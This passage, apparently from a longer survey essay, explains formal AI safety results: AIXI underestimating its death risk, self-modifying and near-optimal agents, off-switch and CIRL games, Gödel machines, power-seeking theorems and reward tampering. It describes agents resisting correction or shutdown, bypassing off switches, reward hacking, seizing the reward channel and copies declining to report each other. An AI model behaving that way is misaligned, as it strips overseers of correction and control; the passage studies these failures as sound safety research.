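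Orseau and Ring's formula defines the best agent but gives no guarantee about any particular one. Using it would require a good model of the universe, and they admit that people know far too little to supply one. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

An embedded agent can also build a successor, which it needs a reason to trust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2014) describes a logical model in which an agent that reasons naively about future versions of itself can put off an important task forever.

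### How AIXI can lose sight of its own risk of death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) represents an agent's death within the usual model as the environment returning no percept. A policy chooses actions only after histories that end in a percept, so without a next percept there is no next action. The probability of death at a given step is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities of all possible percepts. AIXI's hypotheses already allow this sum to be less than 1, because some programs stop producing output.

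Martin and colleagues proved that, for an agent that maximizes value, death in this sense is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 for ever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. Subtracting a constant from every reward would normally not change an agent's behaviour, but if the designers subtract 1, the same agent seeks death, because 0 is now the highest reward it can get.

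AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of dying. Suppose the true environment has a 1% chance of killing the agent at each step. AIXI also considers a safe version of this environment, which produces the same percepts with the same relative probabilities but never kills. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose these are its only two hypotheses and it starts 90% sure of the risky one. The probability of surviving a step is 0.99 under the risky hypothesis and 1 under the safe one, so after surviving $n$ steps, the odds in favour of the risky one are $9 \times 0.99^n$.

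| Steps survived | Belief in the risky environment | Estimated risk at the next step | True risk at the next step | Chance of surviving this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.9% | 1% | 100% |
| 100 | 77% | 0.77% | 1% | 37% |
| 500 | 5.6% | 0.056% | 1% | 0.66% |
| 1,000 | 0.039% | 0.00039% | 1% | 0.0043% |

Only the agent's own death would be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent can't observe that. Watching other machines be destroyed would not help, because both hypotheses predict those observations equally well. Realizability doesn't help either, since the true environment was among the hypotheses from the start.

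Martin and colleagues proved in general that belief in the risky environment never rises relative to belief in its safe twin, and that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero. They state the second result with probability 1 in the risky environment, so we learn nothing from it about the example above, where no agent survives for ever. But their proof also covers the histories the safe twin would produce, which are the ones a lucky survivor sees.

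Very few agents live long enough to become so badly mistaken. In the example, about one in 23,000 survives 1,000 steps. If a company ran 100,000 copies, around four would survive. Each survivor would be almost certain that it was safe, but the company would have seen all the others fail. People should therefore estimate such a risk from records of the whole group rather than from the survivors' experience.

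AIXI keeps some caution. If jumping off a cliff means certain death, AIXI never jumps. The two hypotheses then agree about everything it experiences, so it continues to believe that the cliff may be deadly. Only taking risks and surviving them weakens this belief.

The result also depends on interpreting the missing probability as death, an interpretation Wyeth and Hutter question in their work on value under ignorance. They examine an alternative in which the agent assumes the worst possible rewards after a hypothesis stops making predictions. This doesn't always make the agent more cautious. In their example of a safe and a risky action, no reward is lower than 1, so the pessimistic agent counts on at least 1 per step even after the predictions stop. This raises the value of always taking the risky action from 2/3 to 4/3, enough to overtake the safe policy.

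### Repairs and what they still assume

The most direct repair is to make the agent predict its own actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this version *joint AIXI* and examine it in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the agent's last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, its predictor never fully learns this pattern, although AIXI's original predictor does. Joint AIXI weights hypotheses partly by how well they predict the actions, so a strange enough sequence of actions can make it predict the percepts incorrectly.

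Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they always add up to 1 solves this problem. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the rescaled predictor learns every computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts never stop. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance. Both theorems allow for the worst possible actions, which joint AIXI might never choose, so they don't establish how it would behave. The rescaling also removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as the risk of death, so the rescaled agent cannot represent its own death as the end of its percepts.

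A more ambitious repair is to include the agent among its own hypotheses. This is difficult because adding an agent to the hypotheses changes the best plan, and the hypotheses may again not include the agent that follows the new plan. *Reflective oracles*, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2015, avoid this regress. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, and a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 1 only if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 exactly half the time.

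*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, develops this idea into a theory of embedded agents. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The paper proves that there is a predictor whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use this same predictor. It also proves that the predictions converge to the truth with probability 1 in any universe among the hypotheses. An agent can therefore satisfy realizability even though the world contains it and others like it.

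The theory still needs an uncomputable oracle and exact Bayesian updating over one unbroken history. All agents must start from the same prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A version based on reflective oracles removes the need for a shared prior and the limit on planning, but it assigns arbitrary probabilities to the output of programs that never finish. Both versions keep actions and percepts as separate, well-defined symbols, and neither makes the agent smaller than its world.

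Accurate prediction also does not ensure good behaviour. Dogmatic priors may be an even bigger problem here, because the agent can treat its own departure from a routine as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Any deterministic policy is the agent's best response under some set of beliefs.

The theory also changes how an agent behaves towards its copies. Suppose two identical agents can each cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that regards its copy's choice as independent of its own will defect, since defecting gets it more whatever the copy does. An agent in the theory treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's. It expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. A guarantee proved for independent, self-interested agents may therefore fail for copies of one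 system, which matters if a developer relies on one copy to report another's misbehaviour.

### Surroundings that include the agent

Engineers often lack the model of a program's surroundings that Barwise wanted, but they can write one. An embedded agent may find it impossible to complete a model of its own surroundings, because they include its hardware, its copies and the people who respond to what it does.

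Engineers often work with incomplete models, and some theorems still hold when the agent's model is incomplete. The Golden Handcuffs safety theorem, for example, does not require realizability. But it doesn't cover an agent whose code or memory something else can change.

Engineers can sometimes keep an agent nearly separate from its environment. A chess program that can only output moves can't directly alter its own memory, but a language model that is allowed to run commands on the computer storing its parameters may well be able to. Anyone who applies a theorem to such a system should list every way its outputs could affect its own code, memory and hardware, then block each one or check that the theorem's model includes it. Access controls can't block them all, because the people who decide whether to modify the system or shut it down also read its outputs.

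## Checking whether the guarantee survives small departures from the ideal

A theorem can account for an agent's ability to change its own code and still assume that the agent is a perfect optimizer. No engineered system is one, so a reader needs to know whether the guarantee approximately holds for a nearly ideal agent. This is Barwise's condition that the world be "continuous enough", applied to agents. Researchers have slightly relaxed one assumption in each of a few theorems and worked out what happens.

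### Perfect optimizers that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) adds self-modification to the standard agent model. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and the policy it will follow from the next step onwards. In a second version, it chooses its next utility function instead. The utility function replaces the reward and gives every history a value between 0 and 1. The agent can make any change at any time, which deliberately overestimates what a real system could do.

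Whether this power does harm depends on how the agent calculates the value of its choices. In one of their examples, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which would respond differently:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have by then. It makes the replacement, because it then gets full marks whatever happens on the board.
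- An *ignorant* agent predicts its future as if its present policy would stay in charge. It sees no difference between making the change and not making it, so it may do so by accident. Designers who think in terms of the dualistic model typically build this kind.
- A *realistic* agent predicts how its changed self would act and judges the result by its present utility function. It foresees a successor that plays chess badly, so it leaves the utility function alone.

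The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then at every later step its current policy acts as well, by the original utility function, as the original policy would have. The proof is by induction on time steps. If the agent has acted optimally so far, any successor policy that would do worse after some percept has a strictly lower expected value than the original policy, because the agent's beliefs give every percept a nonzero probability. A perfect optimizer never picks an option with a strictly lower value. A successor may still be bad in situations that the agent's own actions will never lead to.

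The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. Everitt and colleagues also warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct any mistake they made in its utility function. It may also modify itself so that it no longer explores, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

### Agents that fall short by a hundredth

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) replaces the perfect optimizer with an epsilon-optimizer. It measures value as a plain discounted sum, so the maximum value is 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1, or 100 when γ = 0.99.

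Suppose the agent is within ε of the best possible value at the start. Tětek and colleagues proved that its expected loss from step t onwards, compared with going back to its original policy, is at most

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

A loss of δ at step t, discounted to step 1, is $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. This can't exceed ε, so δ is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The other limit holds because an agent can't lose more than the total value available to it.

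With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent starts within 0.01% of the maximum achievable value. The bound on its shortfall then doubles about every 69 steps, reaching about 1 by step 460 and 100, the maximum achievable value, at step 918.

Tětek and colleagues also constructed an agent that comes very close to this bound. At each step it earns 1 for a good action or 0 for a bad one, and each version of the agent appoints the next. With these numbers, versions 1 to 917 take the good action, and every later version takes the bad one, so a test lasting 900 steps would find no bad actions. Discounted to step 1, the loss is $0.99^{917} \times 100$, or just under 0.01, so the agent qualifies as an epsilon-optimizer.

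This is possible because the agent has to be within ε only at the start. Tětek and colleagues also proved that if the agent is still an ε-optimizer after some later history, its loss there is at most ε. A fixed planner that comes within 0.01 of the best value every time it plans therefore never deteriorates. But an agent that can replace its planner may choose a successor with a slightly larger error, and that successor may do the same.

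The bound also averages over what the agent might perceive. Like any limit on the shortfall measured at the start, it allows the agent to lose everything after a rare observation, here one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring.

How much this matters depends on why the designers discount the future. If they care less about later utility, the agent has lost them at most 0.01 by their own measure. But they may have introduced γ only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, in which case later losses matter to them as much as earlier ones. Heavier discounting makes the problem worse. With γ = 0.9, the bound reaches its maximum at step 67.

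### Errors in what the agent values or believes

An agent that perfectly optimizes a slightly wrong utility function does not deteriorate in this way. Tětek and colleagues proved that if the function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 in the example, however long it runs. The errors in the example add up to at most 1 over the whole future, so the agent can overrate its own plan by at most 1 and underrate the best plan by at most 1. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues implies that the agent also preserves its wrong utility function as carefully as it would preserve the right one, so the error never grows. The near-optimizer has the right utility function, but nothing ensures that its successors will pursue it equally well.

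The two errors of 0.01 differ in size, though, because the near-optimizer's is a shortfall in total value, while the error in the utility function can recur at every step. The agent with the wrong utility function has the larger possible loss until step 529, when the near-optimizer's bound overtakes it.

A bound can also stay constant and still be nearly useless. If the agent's probabilities for the next percept are wrong by at most ε, the bound is

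$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

which comes to about 99.5 out of 100 in the example.

| Imperfection, with γ = 0.99 | Worst-case bound at step 1 | At step 460 | At step 918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.01 short of the best total value | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Utility wrong by up to 0.01 at each step | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 at each step | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

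The true worst case for wrong beliefs may be smaller than the bound, but Tětek and colleagues show that it is at least about half as large, which is still serious. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two machines that each earn 1 per step until they break down for good. One never breaks, and the other has a 2% chance of breaking at each step. If the agent believes both have a 1% chance, it is wrong by only 0.01 about each, but it has no reason to prefer the reliable one. If it chooses the other, it loses about two thirds of the possible value. The error in its beliefs would have to fall to about 0.0001 per step to bring the bound down to 2.

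A wrong discount factor can cause just as large a loss. An agent with γ = 0.99 slightly prefers 69 good steps followed by nothing to 69 empty steps followed by good ones forever. If the right factor is 0.999, this choice loses about 87% of the achievable value.

All these bounds describe worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do this badly. Their model also includes no human who might notice the decline and correct it. For errors in utility and belief, they show that random errors can still cause losses within a constant factor of the worst case. They have no such result for near-optimizers, so they do not establish how fast a typical near-optimizer would deteriorate.

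### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines whether a robot has a reason to let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims to maximize value for the human. It can act immediately, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human's decision.

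| Robot's choice | Human presses the switch | Human does not press it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human presses the switch exactly when U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. For example, suppose the robot gives a 90% chance to U = 2 and a 10% chance to U = −8. Acting at once is worth 1.0 on average, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 1.8.

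This guarantee survives some human error. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 1.8 − 2.6e, so the robot still waits as long as e is below about 31%. But the tolerance shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that U = 2. At 99% confidence, it waits only if e is below about 4%. If it is certain, any chance of a mistake makes it stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch.

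They also derived a general formula for the case in which the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^{H}] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative. $\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^{H}]$ measures how strongly the human's willingness to let the robot act increases with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits if Δ is positive, so designers can determine how much human error the guarantee tolerates. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

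Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too uncertain is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their model, the robot learns about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

### A robot with the wrong idea of what humans value

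The proof assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's values are reasonable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programmer has made a mistake. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 to the human half the time and −50 the other half, and a safe action is always worth 1. The human knows which case holds and tells the robot what to do. The robot's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that turns the −50 into +54.

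A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it expects at least 2 in either case. This causes the loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. The human can gain at most 2 in any game, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

The average result improves smoothly as the error becomes less likely. With a 1% chance of a sign error, a human who always gives the right order would get about 1.2 on average. But the sign error itself is not a small departure in the sense of Tětek and colleagues, because one wrong character in the program changes the value of an outcome by 104. A bound based on the size of the error in the utility function therefore does not help.

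Carey points out that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. With the same payoffs, suppose the robot has the right reward function and thinks the human gives a wrong order once in 100 times. The harmful case has a true probability of 50%. If the robot assigns it a prior probability of only 0.1%, a shutdown order is still enough evidence for the robot to obey. If the robot assigns it 0.01%, it concludes that the human has probably made a mistake and carries on. The threshold is about 0.04%. The guarantee therefore tolerates a very large error in the prior, but fails completely if the prior drops by less than another 0.1 percentage points.

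In Carey's game, hard-coding the robot to obey the switch makes a positive average possible again, but only if the robot can't avoid the situations where the switch works. Carey would like a small, verified shutdown module that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong, and a robot with no incentive to remove it.

### When the robot and the human know different things

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the human perfectly rational and the robot's aims correct, but gave each of them private information. In one example, the human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether the deletion program is legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

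| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits for the human's decision, the human's best policy is to allow the program only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average payoff rises to 7/4. The best robot therefore sometimes acts without giving the human a chance to switch it off.

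Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything the robot knows. But bringing the human's knowledge closer to this ideal can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always defers when the human knows only the first digit of her version number, but acts alone on one of the two types of code when she knows the full number. In some games, adding a single message that the robot can send also changes its behaviour from always deferring to almost never deferring.

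The human loses nothing in these examples, because the robot shares her payoffs and acts alone only when that raises the average payoff. But people want an off switch mainly in case the robot's aims are wrong, and in that case a robot that has learned to bypass the switch would be dangerous.

### The Gödel machine

The most demanding design for a self-modifying agent allows no unproved changes. *Gödel Machines*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its entire initial code and its utility function, and it contains a proof searcher that systematically tries ways of constructing proofs. A short history of AI called *2006* (2007) adds that the axioms include whatever people know about the environment, and that a rewrite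 may even destroy the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that each rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck with a change that is merely better than its nearest alternatives. Before making a rewrite, the machine has to prove that continuing to search for a different one would not be more useful. Like any proof about a program, that proof depends on its axioms. If they describe the hardware wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

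The theorem doesn't cover a rewrite that is only probably useful, or a proof with one unproved step. If the machine finds no proof, it keeps its original code, however poor that is. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) replies that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. That is true, but programmers constantly make useful changes that they can't prove are useful.

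### Replacing the proof with tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, considered such proofs impossible in practice and used tests instead. They started with a simple coding agent made of a language model and two software tools. In each of 80 rounds, their system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. This agent studied records of its own test results, proposed an improvement and made the change in its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. The system then tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

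The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems in Python, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements also carried over to other language models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

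Many changes were not improvements. Some agents damaged their own ability to edit code, and the system discarded them. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine would have rejected any rewrite it could not prove useful, but here the descendants of these two agents outscored all the earlier ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, a bad change made further progress harder, and the results were worse.

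Tests can also overstate progress. On the 50 or so Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, noticeably more than on the full set. The starting agent did about equally well on both, so the smaller set was probably not much easier. The larger gain is more likely due to selecting the highest of many scores, which tends to favor lucky results. Small declines are hard to detect. With 200 tasks and a success rate of 50%, chance typically shifts the score by about 3.5 percentage points, so the tests would rarely reveal a change that made the agent one point worse. If a change caused a serious fault in one task out of 1,000, the fault would not appear in 200 tests about 82% of the time.

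The system has a protection that Tětek and colleagues' agents lack. A fixed outer program, which the coding agents can't modify, tests every new version and keeps the old ones, so a bad successor can't permanently replace a good agent. But this protects only what the tests measure, and Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misaligned behaviour. They ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

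Related systems differ in how they select agents and in how much of the system stays fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which approximates the Gödel machine by guiding its search according to how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications. This leaves less of the system fixed.

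### Looking for the error term

A practical test for any theorem about an ideal agent is to look for a version with an error term and check how that term grows with the number of steps, decisions or rewrites. If nobody has proved such a version, the theorem gives no reason to expect anything of a nearly ideal agent. If one exists, the next step is to put realistic numbers into it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) is a good test case. Its agent gets a direct reward for waiting for human approval, so its deference does not depend on uncertainty about human values. It also gets separate rewards for keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing its task. Nayebi weights these rewards so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait, a lie or an irreversible change.

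For a single round, Nayebi proved that the probability of such a failure is at most Cε, where ε combines the errors in the learned rewards and in the agent's planning. C depends on the safety margins, which measure how much reward the agent loses from each kind of failure. If every failure significantly reduces the agent's reward, an agent that is close to optimal on average can't fail often. With three margins of 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 3%. Halving ε halves the limit, which is the kind of continuity engineers want.

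For T rounds, the bound contains the additional factor

$$\frac{\gamma^{-T}-1}{\gamma^{-1}-1}$$

This grows exponentially for the same reason as the bound of Tětek and colleagues, because a failure in a late round barely lowers the discounted value at the first round. The theorem also requires the safety margins to be larger than the most the agent could gain in all later rounds. Nayebi's conditions on the weights imply that this is possible only if γ is below 1/11, so that a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1% of a reward now. For any such γ, the additional factor exceeds 2.5 billion after ten rounds. The bound is then vacuous unless the errors are extraordinarily small, although the agent may still behave well.

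How the theorem measures error also matters. Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorems limit the largest error in any possible history. Developers can estimate an average error from a sample of test cases, but the sample can't rule out a much larger error in a case they didn't test. Even a bound that grows slowly helps only if the error starts small, and a trained network may not be close to optimal for any utility function that people could write down.

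## Checking whether training produces the kind of agent the theorem describes

A developer who trains a network with reinforcement learning chooses a reward. Treating that reward as the network's utility function and applying theorems about optimal agents is justified only if training produces an agent that pursues the reward, or at least pursues some goal. Researchers have argued at length about whether it does, in debates over a family of theorems on power-seeking whose main author later doubted that they mattered much for trained systems.

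### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

Some researchers expect intelligent agents to gather resources and resist being switched off, whatever their goals. Others think this projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) framed the dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They fixed an environment with finitely many states and asked how many of the possible reward functions make a given action optimal.

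To illustrate the argument, suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to a switch that turns the robot off permanently. The right door leads to a hall, from which the robot can enter a library or a workshop and stay there forever. The robot maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so only the final state matters. The three final states are being off, being in the library and being in the workshop, and they have rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

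| Off | Library | Workshop | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

The right door is best in four of the six cases because of a symmetry. In any row where the left door is best, swapping the rewards of "off" and the library gives the library the highest reward, which makes the right door best. Each row where the left door is best therefore has its own partner where the right door is best. The right door is also best in the remaining rows, where the workshop has the highest reward. This holds for any rewards that are all different. With 1,000 final states behind the right door, switching off would be best in only one arrangement in 1,001.

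Turner and colleagues proved a general version that also covers environments involving chance. Suppose the long-run outcomes reachable through one option include a copy of those reachable through another. Then, among all the ways of rearranging a reward function over the states, the first option is optimal at least as often as the second. A robot that has been switched off can't reach any other state, so shutdown leads to the fewest long-run outcomes. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it optimal to avoid an immediate death, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

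They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve many different goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest discounted sum of rewards the agent can get under the reward function R, and the average runs over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2. The hall has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

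The definition of power does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal, and Turner and colleagues give a counterexample. One action keeps three final states within reach, while another leads to only two of them but by a shorter route. The first action gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is optimal for only a third of the reward functions. For the rest, the shorter route is optimal.

### What "most" leaves out

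The theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but designers don't choose a reward at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one, though they suspect rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find. The count therefore doesn't give the probability that a particular company's reward favours resisting shutdown.

The shutdown result also requires an agent that cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. For an agent that discounts future rewards, the symmetry has to cover the intermediate states too, a condition Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. The robot in the example doesn't meet this condition, because the hall has no counterpart on the left. A robot that cares mainly about the next few steps may prefer to be switched off if the hall has a very low reward.

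*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals but argues that the claim may predict little about how future agents behave. It predicts their behavior more reliably if they can expect a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. As the shortcut example suggests, a modest gain in power may not be worth the detour, but complete control could let an agent achieve almost anything.

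Turner and colleagues cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. They still expected the main conclusions to generalize.

### Dropping the assumption of optimality

An agent gains nothing from an option it has not discovered. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues imagine an environment with an astronomically large number of actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to one final state, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. A perfect optimizer has more power in the second state because it can choose among three final states instead of two. A learner that tries actions at random has more power in the first state, because in practice it will never find the two single actions in the second.

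*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, replaced optimality with a weaker condition. A decision procedure is *retargetable* if changing its parameters, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose the robot picks a final state with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where r is the state's reward. It then switches itself off 67% of the time if "off" has a reward of 3, 24% if it has 2, and 9% if it has 1. This robot is far from optimal, because it misses the highest-reward state a third of the time, but it is still more likely to choose the right door in four of the six cases. A robot that always switched itself off, regardless of its rewards, would not be retargetable.

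Turner and Tadepalli proved that any decision procedure is retargetable if it depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes. This covers many imperfect agents, but it assumes that the reward determines what the agent aims for. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes this condition explicit by predicting power-seeking "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

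### Turner's case against treating reward as the goal

Later in 2022, Turner argued that trained systems generally don't meet this condition. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without eating pizza than eat pizza and get no reward.

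In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the scores only to adjust the network's parameters, so the network never has to predict its score or want it. Turner describes reward as strengthening whichever patterns of thought were active in the network when the reward came.

Suppose a developer rewards the robot for reaching the library. Training might produce a robot whose goal is to be in the library, one whose goal is a high score, or one that turns right in every corridor. All three earn the full reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one training produces. The counting argument also depends on rearranging the rewards for different places, but if the robot never enters the workshop during training, the developer could change the workshop's reward from 1 to 3 without changing the trained network.

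In 2023 Turner added a note to an earlier blog post about the power-seeking result, calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment". The theorem was still correct, but Turner no longer believed that reward functions describe, in the way the theorem requires, what trained networks pursue.

Another note from 2023 limits the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without building a planner that predicts rewards. The argument doesn't apply to AIXI, which is such a planner, and may not apply to engineered systems that search for actions with a high predicted reward. Critics reply that the limit is hard to draw, because a network trained without a planner may learn to plan internally. The network might then plan to get reward or to achieve something else, depending on the details of its training.

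Language models often *reward hack*, for example by writing the expected test answers directly into a program instead of solving the problem. This doesn't establish whether training produces the kind of agent the theorem describes, because a model may do it to get a high score or because training happened to reinforce the trick.

### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, allow the agent's goal to differ from the reward it was trained on. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the trained agent has learned one of them. They then consider a new situation where the agent can shut down or avoid shutdown, and prove under some simplifying assumptions that it is likely to avoid shutdown.

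The result depends on what training has fixed and on how probable we take each of the remaining possible goals to be. Suppose training has taught an agent to give shutdown a value of 0.9, and it then meets two new rooms. If the learned goal gives each room an independent random value between 0 and 1, there is a 19% chance that the agent values at least one of them above shutdown. With 100 new rooms, the chance is above 99.99%. So teaching an agent to value shutdown can work in a small environment but fail in a large one, provided that the agent does value new states at random.

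Nobody has shown that a network fills the gaps in its training this way. It might treat an unfamiliar room like the most similar familiar one, in which case 100 new rooms would not provide 100 independent chances. It might also have no stable goal that covers such situations. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't test for these possibilities, because it assumes that the agent has learned a goal.

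### The argument that advanced agents would take over their own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with the way it receives its reward, with potentially catastrophic results. Their example is a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera.

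If the reward follows the camera, the agent gets the maximum for as long as the paper stays in place. It then has a reason to stop people from removing the paper, and to keep using more resources to make this ever less likely. The argument has the form of a theorem but rests on six premises about advanced agents, most of them claims about what is likely:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment.
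2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands what it could gain by testing its hypotheses.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. The test costs it little under either hypothesis.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough to include some way of taking control of the reward.
6. It can beat weaker opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

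AIXI has the first two properties by definition. An agent that can only send short messages through a monitored channel might lack the fifth. The list also rests on the assumption that the agent plans in order to receive reward, which is the most doubtful part for learned systems. Turner's robot that always turns right would never hold up the sheet of paper. An agent that had learned to want the library would have no reason to do so either, even if it knew that the camera controlled its reward.

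The third premise is also a claim about learning. People who train a network never state the hypothesis "reward is what the camera sees" to it. Whether the network ends up pursuing a goal about the camera, the box or the state of the world depends on which of these training makes most likely, and researchers can try to measure that.

### Testing whether models follow the grader

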